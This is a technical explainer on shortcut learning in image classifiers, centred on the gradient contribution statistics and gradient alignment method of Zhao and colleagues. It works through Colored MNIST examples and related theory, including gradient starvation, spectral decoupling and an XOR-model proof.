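# Gradient contribution statistics for detecting and correcting shortcut learning

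## What is a shortcut, and which training samples teach it?

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model solves its training task with an easy cue that happens to accompany the right answer, instead of with the features that define the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, including real-world use. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in the training photographs. Another is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but was surprisingly inaccurate on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

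Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut. Practitioners usually split a single dataset at random into training and test sets, so the cue predicts the answer equally well in both. Exposing the shortcut requires test data in which the cue no longer predicts the correct answer.

Some researchers look for the problem earlier, during training. Each training example pushes the network's outputs by some amount, and the size of these pushes shows whether examples that fit the cue have the most influence on training. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds a correction method on this idea. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, and the same group extended it that year in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*.

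### A red zero and a green zero

The usual teaching example is Colored MNIST. The original MNIST has 60,000 grey training images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. To make the coloured version, researchers pair each digit with one of ten colours, so that most zeros are red and most ones are yellow. They give the few remaining images of each digit one of the other nine colours. The task is still to name the digit, but a classifier can now use either the shape, which is the intrinsic feature, or the colour, which is the shortcut (many papers say "bias attribute").

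Most later work uses the vocabulary of *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). A training sample is bias-aligned if a rule based only on the shortcut classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if that rule classifies it wrongly. In Colored MNIST, for example, a red zero is bias-aligned and a green zero is bias-conflicting. The distinction is sharp there because the dataset's creators assigned the colors. It can be less clear in natural data, as Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) acknowledge in a footnote to *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*.

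ρ (rho) is the share of aligned samples in the training set. At ρ = 98%, Colored MNIST has about 58,800 aligned images and 1,200 conflicting ones. Roughly 120 of the conflicting images are zeros, and perhaps 13 of those are green. At ρ = 99.5%, only 300 conflicting images remain across all ten digits. With ten digits and ten colours, ρ = 10% means no correlation, because every colour is equally common for every digit.

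Some papers use ρ for the share of conflicting samples instead of the share of aligned ones. Ahn and colleagues do this, so their values of 0.5%, 1% and 5% correspond to aligned shares of 99.5%, 99% and 95%.

### How a classifier is trained

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. For each image it produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

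$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ for the image $x$. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Classifier training usually measures how wrong a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when p is 99%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 4.6 when p is 1%, so a confident mistake has a much larger loss than a hesitant right answer.

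The gradient of this loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each number it depends on increases slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also take the gradient with respect to the logits, which gives only ten numbers for ten classes. Zhao and colleagues call the magnitude of this gradient a sample's gradient contribution and use it to see which samples dominate training.

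Each training step uses the combined gradient of a batch of samples, often 256, rather than the whole training set. A full pass through the data is called an epoch. At ρ = 98%, a batch of 256 contains about five conflicting samples on average, and at 99.5% it contains one or two.

All of this usually serves one goal, which is to make the average loss over the training samples as small as possible:

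$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

In this formula, θ stands for the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the network, and ℓ for the loss on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or "vanilla" training in several of the papers. Every sample has the same weight in the average.

### Why the average loss leaves the shortcut in place

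Suppose a model for Colored MNIST at ρ = 98% ignores shape and classifies each image by its color, labeling every red digit "zero". It is right on 98% of the training images.

A model that uses only colour also has a low loss. Its loss is lowest when it gives 98% probability to the digit that goes with the colour and spreads the remaining 2% evenly over the other nine digits. The average loss is then about 0.14, compared with 2.30 for a model that guesses uniformly among ten digits, so colour alone removes about 94% of the loss. On test images in which colour is unrelated to the digit, the same model would have chance accuracy, 10%.

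The aligned samples cannot correct this. A red zero fits both the colour rule and the shape rule, and 98% of the training images are like it. Only the 1,200 conflicting images distinguish the two rules. They account for most of the remaining loss (about 0.12 of the 0.14), but a large network can reduce that loss by memorising them one by one instead of learning shape. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a small synthetic problem with a fast-to-learn spurious feature, a slower core feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model used the spurious feature for the majority and the noise to memorise the minority, and it did poorly on new minority cases.

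Real networks trained on Colored MNIST score between the two rules. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, ERM at ρ = 98% reached 73.6% accuracy on test data without the correlation, far better than a pure colour rule and far worse than is possible using the digits.

A correlated cue causes this damage only if it is also easier to learn than the task. Nam and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the roles of cue and task. With ρ = 99% and the digit as the target, accuracy on uncorrelated test data was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. With colour as the target and the digit as the possible shortcut, the same correlation barely lowered accuracy, from 100% to 99.97%. They call the first kind of bias malignant and the second benign.

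### The benchmarks

Five datasets carry most of the evidence on gradient alignment.

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Training images in the standard version | ρ in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit, 0–9 | colour | 60,000 | 95% to 99.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, first set | object, ten classes | type of image corruption | 50,000 | 95% to 99.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10, second set | object, ten classes | type of image corruption | 50,000 | 95% to 99.5% |
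| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 95% |
| CelebA hair colour | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 99% |

CIFAR10 is a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cars. Nam and colleagues made two sets from it by pairing each kind of object with a way of degrading the picture. The first set uses snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. The second uses four kinds of noise and five kinds of blur, and leaves the tenth kind of object undegraded. Objects in small degraded photographs are much harder to recognise than digits, so all scores on these two sets are low.

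Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of each class in its expected habitat. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The table of counts in Idrissi and colleagues labels these groups the wrong way round.) *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that three of the species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds.

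CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. In its standard form, the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right on only about 55% of the 162,770 training images, far below the 99% in the table. Nearly all the blond people are women, with only 1,387 images showing blond men, but the people who are not blond divide almost evenly into 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Reaching ρ = 99% requires leaving out nearly all the women who are not blond.

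Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA are old by the standards of the field but still in use, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) calls them standard benchmarks. A result on one of them may not carry over to other data. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the rankings of 22 correction methods across benchmarks and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. Waterbirds and CelebA passed their three validity tests, which check whether ERM fails on some groups, whether scores differ between methods, and whether similar benchmarks agree. Even so, results on the two were only mildly correlated.

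### Unbiased and worst-group accuracy

High accuracy on aligned test samples can be a sign that a network has learned the shortcut. On the second Corrupted CIFAR10 set at ρ = 99%, the ERM network of Zhao and colleagues classified 99.6% of aligned test images correctly. A network trained on uncorrelated data classified only 79.5% of aligned images correctly, because the objects are hard to recognise. The ERM network scored higher by telling corruptions apart, and its accuracy was 20.6% on test data where corruption and object were unrelated.

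That last figure is unbiased accuracy, which is accuracy on a test set where the shortcut carries no information about the label. Waterbirds and CelebA do not come with such a test set in the form Zhao and colleagues need, so the researchers compute accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of label and shortcut in each dataset, then average the four results with equal weight.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained with ERM on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the group sizes in training, and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so the failure did not show up in training accuracy.

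Unbiased accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. For example, four groups with accuracies of 99%, 98%, 75% and 60% have an unbiased accuracy of 83% but a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Zhao and colleagues also balance the number of images per class in Waterbirds and CelebA, whose standard versions have very uneven class sizes (about 15% of CelebA's training images show blond hair). Idrissi and colleagues found that class balancing alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on average over four datasets. The Waterbirds and CelebA scores of Zhao and colleagues therefore cannot be compared directly with standard worst-group results.

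Baseline results also vary widely between papers. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 99%, ERM scored 50.3% in Nam et al., 60.7% in Zhao et al. and 79.1% in Ahn et al. These papers used different networks and training settings, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Finding the conflicting samples, then emphasising them

The way to correct a shortcut depends on what is known about it beforehand. In the easiest case, every training image has a bias label, such as its colour or background. Group distributionally robust optimisation, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs these labels because it trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Labelling every image by hand is expensive. Other methods require knowing only the type of shortcut. For example, someone who suspects that a model relies on texture can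 build a network that processes only small patches of an image, then train a second network to rely on other features.

Often nobody knows what the shortcut is, so correction has to rest on an assumption about how shortcuts behave, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes. The usual assumption is that networks learn shortcuts early and easily. This can mislead, because signals from the learning process may instead reflect ordinary difficulty or noise, as *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) warns. For example, a badly written zero is hard to classify whatever its colour. Methods for unknown shortcuts have also relied on bias labels in the validation data that researchers use to choose settings and stopping times. When Idrissi and colleagues removed those labels, the average worst-group accuracy of one such method, Just Train Twice, fell by 19.7 points.

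Many of these methods work in two stages, first identifying the conflicting samples and then emphasising them. Just Train Twice is a simple example. It briefly trains an ordinary network, on the theory that an undertrained network relies on the shortcut and so makes its mistakes on conflicting samples. It then trains a final network on a dataset that repeats the misclassified samples many times. Nam and colleagues run both stages at the same time, training one deliberately biased network and a second that gives more weight to the samples that are hard for the first.

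Zhao and colleagues use two separate stages. The first gives each sample a bias-conflicting score between 0 and 1, and a threshold on this score divides the training set into two groups. The second trains a new network with different weights for the groups. Static reweighting, the simplest way to choose the weights, uses the group sizes. At ρ = 98%, there are 49 aligned samples for every conflicting one, so each aligned sample gets 1/49 of a conflicting sample's weight. Gradient alignment replaces these fixed counts with the two groups' gradient contributions, recalculated at every training step. Both methods need at least a few conflicting samples in the training set. At ρ = 100% there are none, so colour and shape fit the data equally well.

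## How is a sample's gradient contribution measured, and what does it reveal?

Each training sample's gradient contribution is a number between 0 and 2. It is close to 0 when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, and close to 2 when it assigns almost none. Zhao and colleagues add these up separately for the aligned and the conflicting samples in each batch, then track the two totals through training to see which group contributes more.

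### From the loss to 2 − 2p

Take one image whose correct class is $y$. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Now raise a single logit $z_c$ slightly. The second term grows at the rate $e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is just the probability $p_c$. The first term changes only if $c$ is the correct class, and then it adds −1. So

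$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. In other words, the gradient on the logits is the list of predicted probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with a 1 in the correct position and zeros elsewhere. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, call this difference the error vector.

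The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The correct class has the entry $p − 1$, writing $p$ for $p_y$, so its absolute value is $1 − p$. The wrong classes share the remaining probability, so their entries also add up to $1 − p$:

$$g = (1 - p) + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c = 2 - 2p$$

For example, a model might assign three classes probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.16, 0.11, 0.04) and the contribution is 0.31. If the third is correct, the gradient is (0.84, 0.11, −0.96) and the contribution is 1.92.

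Both the loss and the contribution depend only on p, so they rank individual samples in the same order. They behave differently when summed over samples, because the loss has no upper limit. An image with p = 0.01% has twice the loss of an image with p = 1% (9.2 against 4.6) but almost the same contribution (2.00 against 1.98). A few extreme mistakes therefore cannot dominate a sum of contributions.

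The choice of norm matters a little. Paul and colleagues use the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares, which also depends on how the probability assigned to incorrect classes is spread among them. With ten classes and p = 0, the L2 norm is 1.41 if one incorrect class has all the probability and 1.05 if nine share it equally. The L1 norm is 2 in both cases. *Learning Debiased Models with Dynamic Gradient Alignment and Bias-conflicting Sample Mining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method that uses only the correct class's entry. This halves every contribution compared with the L1 norm and leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged.

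### Two totals per batch

Let $A_t$ be the aligned samples in the batch at training step $t$, and $C_t$ the conflicting ones. The totals are

$$g_A^t = \sum_{i \in A_t} (2 - 2p_i), \qquad g_C^t = \sum_{j \in C_t} (2 - 2p_j)$$

Gradient contribution statistics add only a subtraction and an addition per sample, because the network already computes every $p_i$ to obtain the loss. Measuring the size of each sample's gradient with respect to all the parameters would take far more computation, since ordinary training computes only the combined gradient of the batch.

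Object-detection researchers had used this kind of total before. A detector may have to judge a million candidate boxes in one image, most of which contain only easily rejected background. In *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, Li, Liu and Wang (2018) measured each box's gradient by the gap between its predicted probability and its label of 0 or 1. They found that although each easy box has a tiny gradient, together the easy boxes can overwhelm the few hard ones.

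In *Equalization Loss v2*, Tan, Lu and colleagues (2020) used this idea to measure balance in a detector with 1,203 categories, many of them rare. For each category, they divided the accumulated gradient from its own objects by the accumulated gradient from everything else. The ratio was close to 1 for common categories and close to 0 for rare ones. They preferred it to a ratio of sample counts because many easy samples can have a smaller total gradient than a few hard ones. Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to groups that cut across the categories, such as red zeros and green zeros.

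### A worked batch

A batch of 256 Colored MNIST images at ρ = 98% would contain about 251 aligned and 5 conflicting images. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%, so every image contributes 1.8. The table uses illustrative probabilities to compare this starting point with three states the network could reach later.

| What the network has learned | p, aligned | p, conflicting | Aligned total | Conflicting total |
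|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 451.8 | 9.0 |
| Colour | 0.99 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Colour, plus the conflicting images by heart | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Shape | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

At the start, the total gradient contribution of the aligned images is 50 times that of the conflicting images, because there are 50 times as many aligned images. Once the network has learned colour, the conflicting total is about twice the aligned total. Someone who took only this late measurement would conclude that training was roughly balanced, or even tilted towards the conflicting images, although the network is already biased.

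The whole curve is more informative. Between the first two rows, the aligned total falls by 99% while the conflicting total rises slightly, so the network has improved on only one group. Dividing each total by the number of images in the group shows which group the network gets wrong. In the second row, the average is 0.02 for aligned images and 1.96 for conflicting ones, a nearly hundredfold difference. The undivided totals show how much gradient each group supplies.

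A network that has learned shape returns to a ratio of 50 to 1, so a good model does not have balanced totals under ERM. A network that has learned colour and memorised the exceptions has the same totals, and no statistic based only on p for the training images can distinguish the two networks.

Random batch sampling also adds noise. At ρ = 98%, about one batch in 175 contains no conflicting images, and at ρ = 99.5% more than a quarter of batches contain none. In those batches, the conflicting total is zero whatever the network has learned. Li and colleagues smooth their batch counts with a moving average, and Tan and colleagues accumulate gradients from the start of training. Zhao and colleagues, however, define their totals for each batch separately, so only the trend over many batches is informative.

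### The curves for ordinary training

Zhao and colleagues plot both totals for ERM on Colored MNIST. Their network has three hidden layers of 100 units each and trains for 200 epochs, or about 47,000 batches. Early in training, the aligned total is far larger than the conflicting one, and the network quickly becomes biased towards colour. Later the gap shrinks, and both totals become so much smaller that the plot includes an enlarged view of them.

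This narrowing does not fix the model. At ρ = 98%, ERM finished at 73.5% unbiased accuracy, and even its best epoch reached only 73.6%. With gradient alignment, the same network on the same schedule finished at 88.6%. The curves in the earlier version of the work show the same pattern, although its ERM network scored only 61.5% at the same ρ.

The curves also track unbiased accuracy under two other training methods. With static reweighting, the total gradient contribution of bias-conflicting samples starts close to that of bias-aligned samples but later falls behind, and unbiased accuracy rises quickly and then declines. Gradient alignment keeps the two totals balanced, and accuracy stays high.

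Zhao and colleagues call the statistics a "barometer" of the optimisation process and, in the abstract of their AAAI paper, a reliable indicator of whether aligned samples dominate. The statistics are a practical diagnostic because they require only training images with known groups, not an unbiased test set. But the evidence for their reliability is thin, consisting of three training methods on a synthetic dataset with a single shortcut.

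### Is the imbalance a cause?

Zhao and colleagues use the curves to explain the network's bias as well as measure it. They argue that the network becomes biased because the aligned contributions overwhelm the others at the beginning of training. The curves alone cannot establish this, because a contribution is a function of p and so partly reflects what the network has already learned. The aligned total falls because the network has learned colour, and it would fall in the same way if something other than the early imbalance had led the network to learn colour.

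Testing whether gradient contributions cause the bias requires changing the contributions while keeping the images, the network and the length of training fixed, then checking whether the bias changes too. Apart from gradient alignment itself, the closest test is an experiment on the order of training at ρ = 98%.

| Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–200 | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | ERM | 73.6% |
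| Aligned images only | Gradient alignment | 80.9% |
| Conflicting images only | Gradient alignment | 87.5% |
| Gradient alignment | Gradient alignment | 89.1% |

The last three runs have the same second half, so the differences between them come from the first half. The run that started with only aligned images scored 8.2 points lower than the run that was balanced throughout. The order was the same in the earlier version, but the scores were lower (71.1%, 75.8% and 81.7%). This supports the idea that early domination by one group does lasting harm, but leaving out a whole group changes which images the network trains on as well as the size of their gradients. A cleaner experiment would keep both groups in every batch, vary only the aligned group's weight early on, and give every run the same second half.

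Tan and colleagues tried such an intervention on a related problem in object detection, learning rare categories. They changed the weights of the gradients without changing how they sampled images. When they scaled down the gradients from other objects and background, average precision on rare categories rose from 1.9 to 7.3 out of 100. It rose to 14.9 when they also scaled up the gradients from the category's own objects. So the relative size of gradients can affect what a network learns about rare classes. Unlike a shortcut, though, a rare class involves no misleading cue.

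Many gradient diagnostics are supported only by correlations. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026), for instance, compared six object detectors and found that those with smaller gradients in their classification layers tended to detect objects better, with a correlation of −0.81. This could help someone choose among detectors, but it does not show that shrinking the gradient would improve any of them.

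### Adding sizes leaves out direction

The contribution totals add up the sizes of gradients. A training step, however, depends on the sum of the gradients themselves, and gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Two gradients of +1 and −1 have a total size of 2 and a sum of 0. In general, the norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms:

$$\Big\| \sum_i g_i \Big\| \le \sum_i \| g_i \|$$

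For example, a network that uses only colour gives every red image the same output. In a set of 450 red images at ρ = 98%, 441 are zeros and the other nine are one image of each remaining digit. The network's loss on this set is lowest when its output is 98% for "zero" and about 0.2% for each other digit.

At that point each red zero pushes the "zero" logit up by 0.02, and each of the nine exceptions pushes it down by 0.98. Each group's pushes total 8.82, so they cancel, as do the pushes on the other nine logits. Yet the contribution totals are nearly equal, at 17.6 for the aligned images and 18.0 for the conflicting ones, even though the network has learned nothing about shape.

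A measure that includes direction has to compare gradients with one another. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, introduced one to work out how large a batch can be before training becomes less efficient. With $g_i$ now standing for sample $i$'s gradient on all the parameters, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2}{\big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|g_i\|_2^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \langle g_i, g_j \rangle}$$

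The last term in the denominator contains the inner products between different samples' gradients, which do not appear in the contribution totals. An inner product is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If all $n$ gradients are identical, Δ is 1/n, and if they are all perpendicular, it is 1. *GIFT* (2026) notes that Δ exceeds 1 exactly when the inner products have a negative sum, which means the gradients partly cancel.

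Cancellation also explains why equal gradients at the end of training are no evidence of a fair model. Let $G_A$ and $G_C$ be the summed parameter gradients of all aligned and all conflicting training samples. ERM stops making progress at a stationary point, where the gradient of the average loss is zero:

$$G_A + G_C = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G_A = -G_C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|G_A\| = \|G_C\|$$

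The two groups' summed gradients are then equal in size and opposite in direction, whether the network uses colour, shape or memory. The contribution totals can still differ at such a point because they are computed at the logits and add up the size of each sample's gradient.

### What a sample's size does show

The size of a sample's gradient limits the sample's influence on other examples. According to Paul and colleagues, removing a sample from a batch changes the rate at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the removed sample's parameter-gradient norm. The constant depends on the other example and not on the removed one. A sample with a small gradient therefore has little immediate effect on the rest. They point out that a sample with a large gradient may also have little effect, because large gradients may cancel.

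This result concerns gradients with respect to the parameters, whereas gradient contribution uses gradients with respect to the logits. The parameter gradient combines the error vector with the effect of each parameter on each logit. Paul and colleagues show that the size of the error vector is a good substitute for the size of the parameter gradient when those effects are nearly perpendicular for different classes and similar in size across classes and samples. In their experiments on ordinary image datasets, the substitute seemed to become accurate after a few epochs. It therefore has the least support at the start of training, when Zhao and colleagues say the harmful imbalance occurs. In the worked batch, the early lead is 50 to 1, so only a very large error in the substitute could reverse it.

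An image with a very low p, and therefore a large contribution, may contradict the shortcut, have a wrong label or be hard to read. Li and colleagues found that a fully trained detector still had many very hard boxes, more than boxes of medium difficulty. They treated these as outliers and reduced their weight. Paul and colleagues likewise improved accuracy by leaving out a small number of the highest-scoring examples, especially when some labels were wrong. Shortcut correction instead gives more weight to samples that conflict with the shortcut, which have large contributions once the network has learned it.

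### The groups have to come from somewhere else

Computing the totals therefore requires a separate way to assign each sample to a group. When the shortcut is unknown, estimating the groups from the same network's probabilities would be circular, because samples called "conflicting" for their low p have a high average contribution by definition. Zhao and colleagues instead train separate, deliberately biased networks to estimate the groups.

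Other gradient methods detect the shortcut directly, so they don't need group labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* breaks a network's internal representation into a few recurring patterns, or concepts, and uses gradients to identify the biased ones. On Colored MNIST, biased networks had a concept that matched the colour shortcut with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.6. The method requires images that contain the biased attribute, but the attribute need not be correlated with the label in those images.

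Assigning images to the wrong group distorts the comparison between groups much more late in training than at the start. Suppose two of the five conflicting images in the worked batch are miscounted as aligned. At the start, the aligned total rises from 451.8 to 455.4 and the conflicting total falls from 9.0 to 5.4, so the aligned group still dominates. After the network has learned colour, the aligned total rises from 5.0 to 8.9 and the conflicting total falls from 9.8 to 5.9, so two misplaced images out of 256 reverse which group has the larger total.

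## Why does an early lead by aligned samples leave a lasting shortcut?

Aligned samples dominate ordinary training only at the beginning. Once the network has learned colour, the few conflicting samples together contribute about as much gradient as all the aligned ones. Even then, the network often doesn't learn shape from them, because learning colour removes most of the gradient that would have led it to learn shape. A large network can also fit the conflicting samples by memorising them.

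### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when one feature already produces the right answers, leaving little gradient for learning another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which presents the effect as partly beneficial. A network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual samples, but it also misses rare features that are very informative. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of training with cross-entropy.

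A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has to tell zeros from ones, and that colour $c$ and shape $s$ each take the value +1 or −1. Colour is the stronger signal, so it enters with a factor of 4:

$$f = 4 w_c\, c + w_s\, s$$

The margin $m$ is $f$ for one class and $-f$ for the other, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. For an aligned image, gradient descent raises the colour weight at the rate $4(1 - p)$ and the shape weight at the rate $1 - p$. The factor $1 - p$ is half the image's gradient contribution.

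If every image is aligned and both weights start at zero, $w_c$ is always four times $w_s$, and the margin is 17 times $w_s$. The model reaches p = 99% at a margin of 4.6, when the shape weight is only 0.27. Without colour, the shape weight would have to reach 4.6 for the same p. Once p reaches 99%, 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so the gradient on the shape weight is fifty times smaller than at the start. With the shape weight at 0.27, an image with the wrong colour gets a margin of −4.05, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 1.7%.

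At ρ = 98%, while the shape weight is still small, the colour weight stops growing when aligned images have p = 98% and conflicting ones have p = 2%, because the two groups' pushes on it then cancel. Their pushes on the shape weight add up, since shape is right for both groups, but the average push is only 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039, about 13 times weaker than the 0.5 at the start. This small model would still learn shape eventually, because it has no other way to fit the conflicting images.

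If each group has half the total weight from the first step, the pushes on colour cancel, so the colour weight stays at zero and shape receives the full 0.5.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that when training weakly couples two features of unequal strength, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and an extremely wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. They also demonstrated gradient starvation in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. When they shifted the training points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

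### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. With two classes, the loss for one image becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\kappa}{2} f^2$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the colour-and-shape model with κ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.6 for every image, aligned or conflicting. Any colour weight would push the two groups' margins apart, so the best solution has a colour weight of 0 and a shape weight of 1.6. That is true at any ρ below 100%.

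Real networks trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. Pezeshki and colleagues used a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which colour predicts the training label 80% or 90% of the time but usually predicts the wrong label at test time. ERM scored 23.7% and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. When the test images contained colour but no digit, the ERM and spectral decoupling networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The ERM network was far more confident in its colour-based predictions, while the spectral decoupling network had learned shape well enough to outweigh colour.

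The comparison has two weaknesses. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape matches the label in only 75% of the training images, and colour predicts it better. The researchers also used the test data to choose settings, as is usual for this dataset. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, but with a modified penalty that has four settings to tune.

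### A proof for a small nonlinear network

A nearly linear network cannot show how features form inside a real one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Both layers are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of updating the weights after each batch.

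Each input is a list of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label, which makes the rule hard to learn. The third value is the shortcut and equals the label in a fraction ρ of the samples. All other values are noise.

Training goes through three phases, whose lengths depend on the learning rate η and the initial size θ of the weights.

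| Phase | Approximate number of steps | Shortcut | XOR signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d / d}\;/\;\eta$ | Each neuron's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight | Barely changes |
| Ib | $\log\log d\;/\;\eta$ | Grows exponentially | Also grows, but from a much smaller start |
| II | $(\log d/\log\log d + \log(1/\theta))\;/\;\eta$ | Growth slows but continues | Almost stops growing |

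By the end of phase Ib, the network's predictions depend entirely on the shortcut, although most of training remains. Nothing has suppressed the XOR signal yet. Both features grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut also gets a constant boost that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$.

Suppression begins in phase II. Aligned samples now have a margin of about +γ and conflicting samples about −γ. The growth of the shortcut weight in one step is roughly proportional to

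$$\rho - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

so it continues until the network gives aligned samples a probability of ρ. As γ rises, the growth of the XOR signal shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$. This is gradient starvation again. The theorem concludes that accuracy approaches 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones, after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

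The phase II result requires an extreme correlation, in which the share of conflicting samples shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, so it does not cover a fixed ρ such as 98%. The phase I results hold at any fixed ρ above 50%.

For a fixed ρ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the network did learn XOR when the conflicting share was large enough. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others kept the shortcut. The calculation follows a single neuron that has already learned the shortcut, and gives the rate at which its XOR signal grows:

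$$R = 2\rho(1-\rho)\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

R is 0.40 at ρ = 90%, 0.15 at 98% and 0.05 at 99.5%. Raising ρ from 98% to 99.5% makes the signal take about three times as long to catch up. At the correlations used in the benchmarks, the outcome in practice may depend on whether training lasts long enough for that to happen.

The proof also assumes fresh samples at every step, so the network cannot memorise them, whereas the Colored MNIST network of Zhao and colleagues saw every image 200 times. The choice of optimiser may matter too. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues found in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam, a common alternative to SGD, is more resistant to the preference for simple solutions, but switching to Adam did not help in the small example of Pezeshki and colleagues.

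### How margins speed up and slow down

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculated how each group's margin moves in the first moments of training. Like Pezeshki and colleagues, they assume an extremely wide network. They also assume that separate parts of it process the intrinsic feature and the shortcut, and that in the simplest case each feature has one strength, the same for all samples. With strengths $\beta_c$ for the intrinsic (core) feature and $\beta_s$ for the shortcut, the margins initially change at these speeds:

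$$\text{aligned: } \frac{\beta_c + \beta_s(2\rho-1)}{2} \qquad \text{conflicting: } \frac{\beta_c - \beta_s(2\rho-1)}{2}$$

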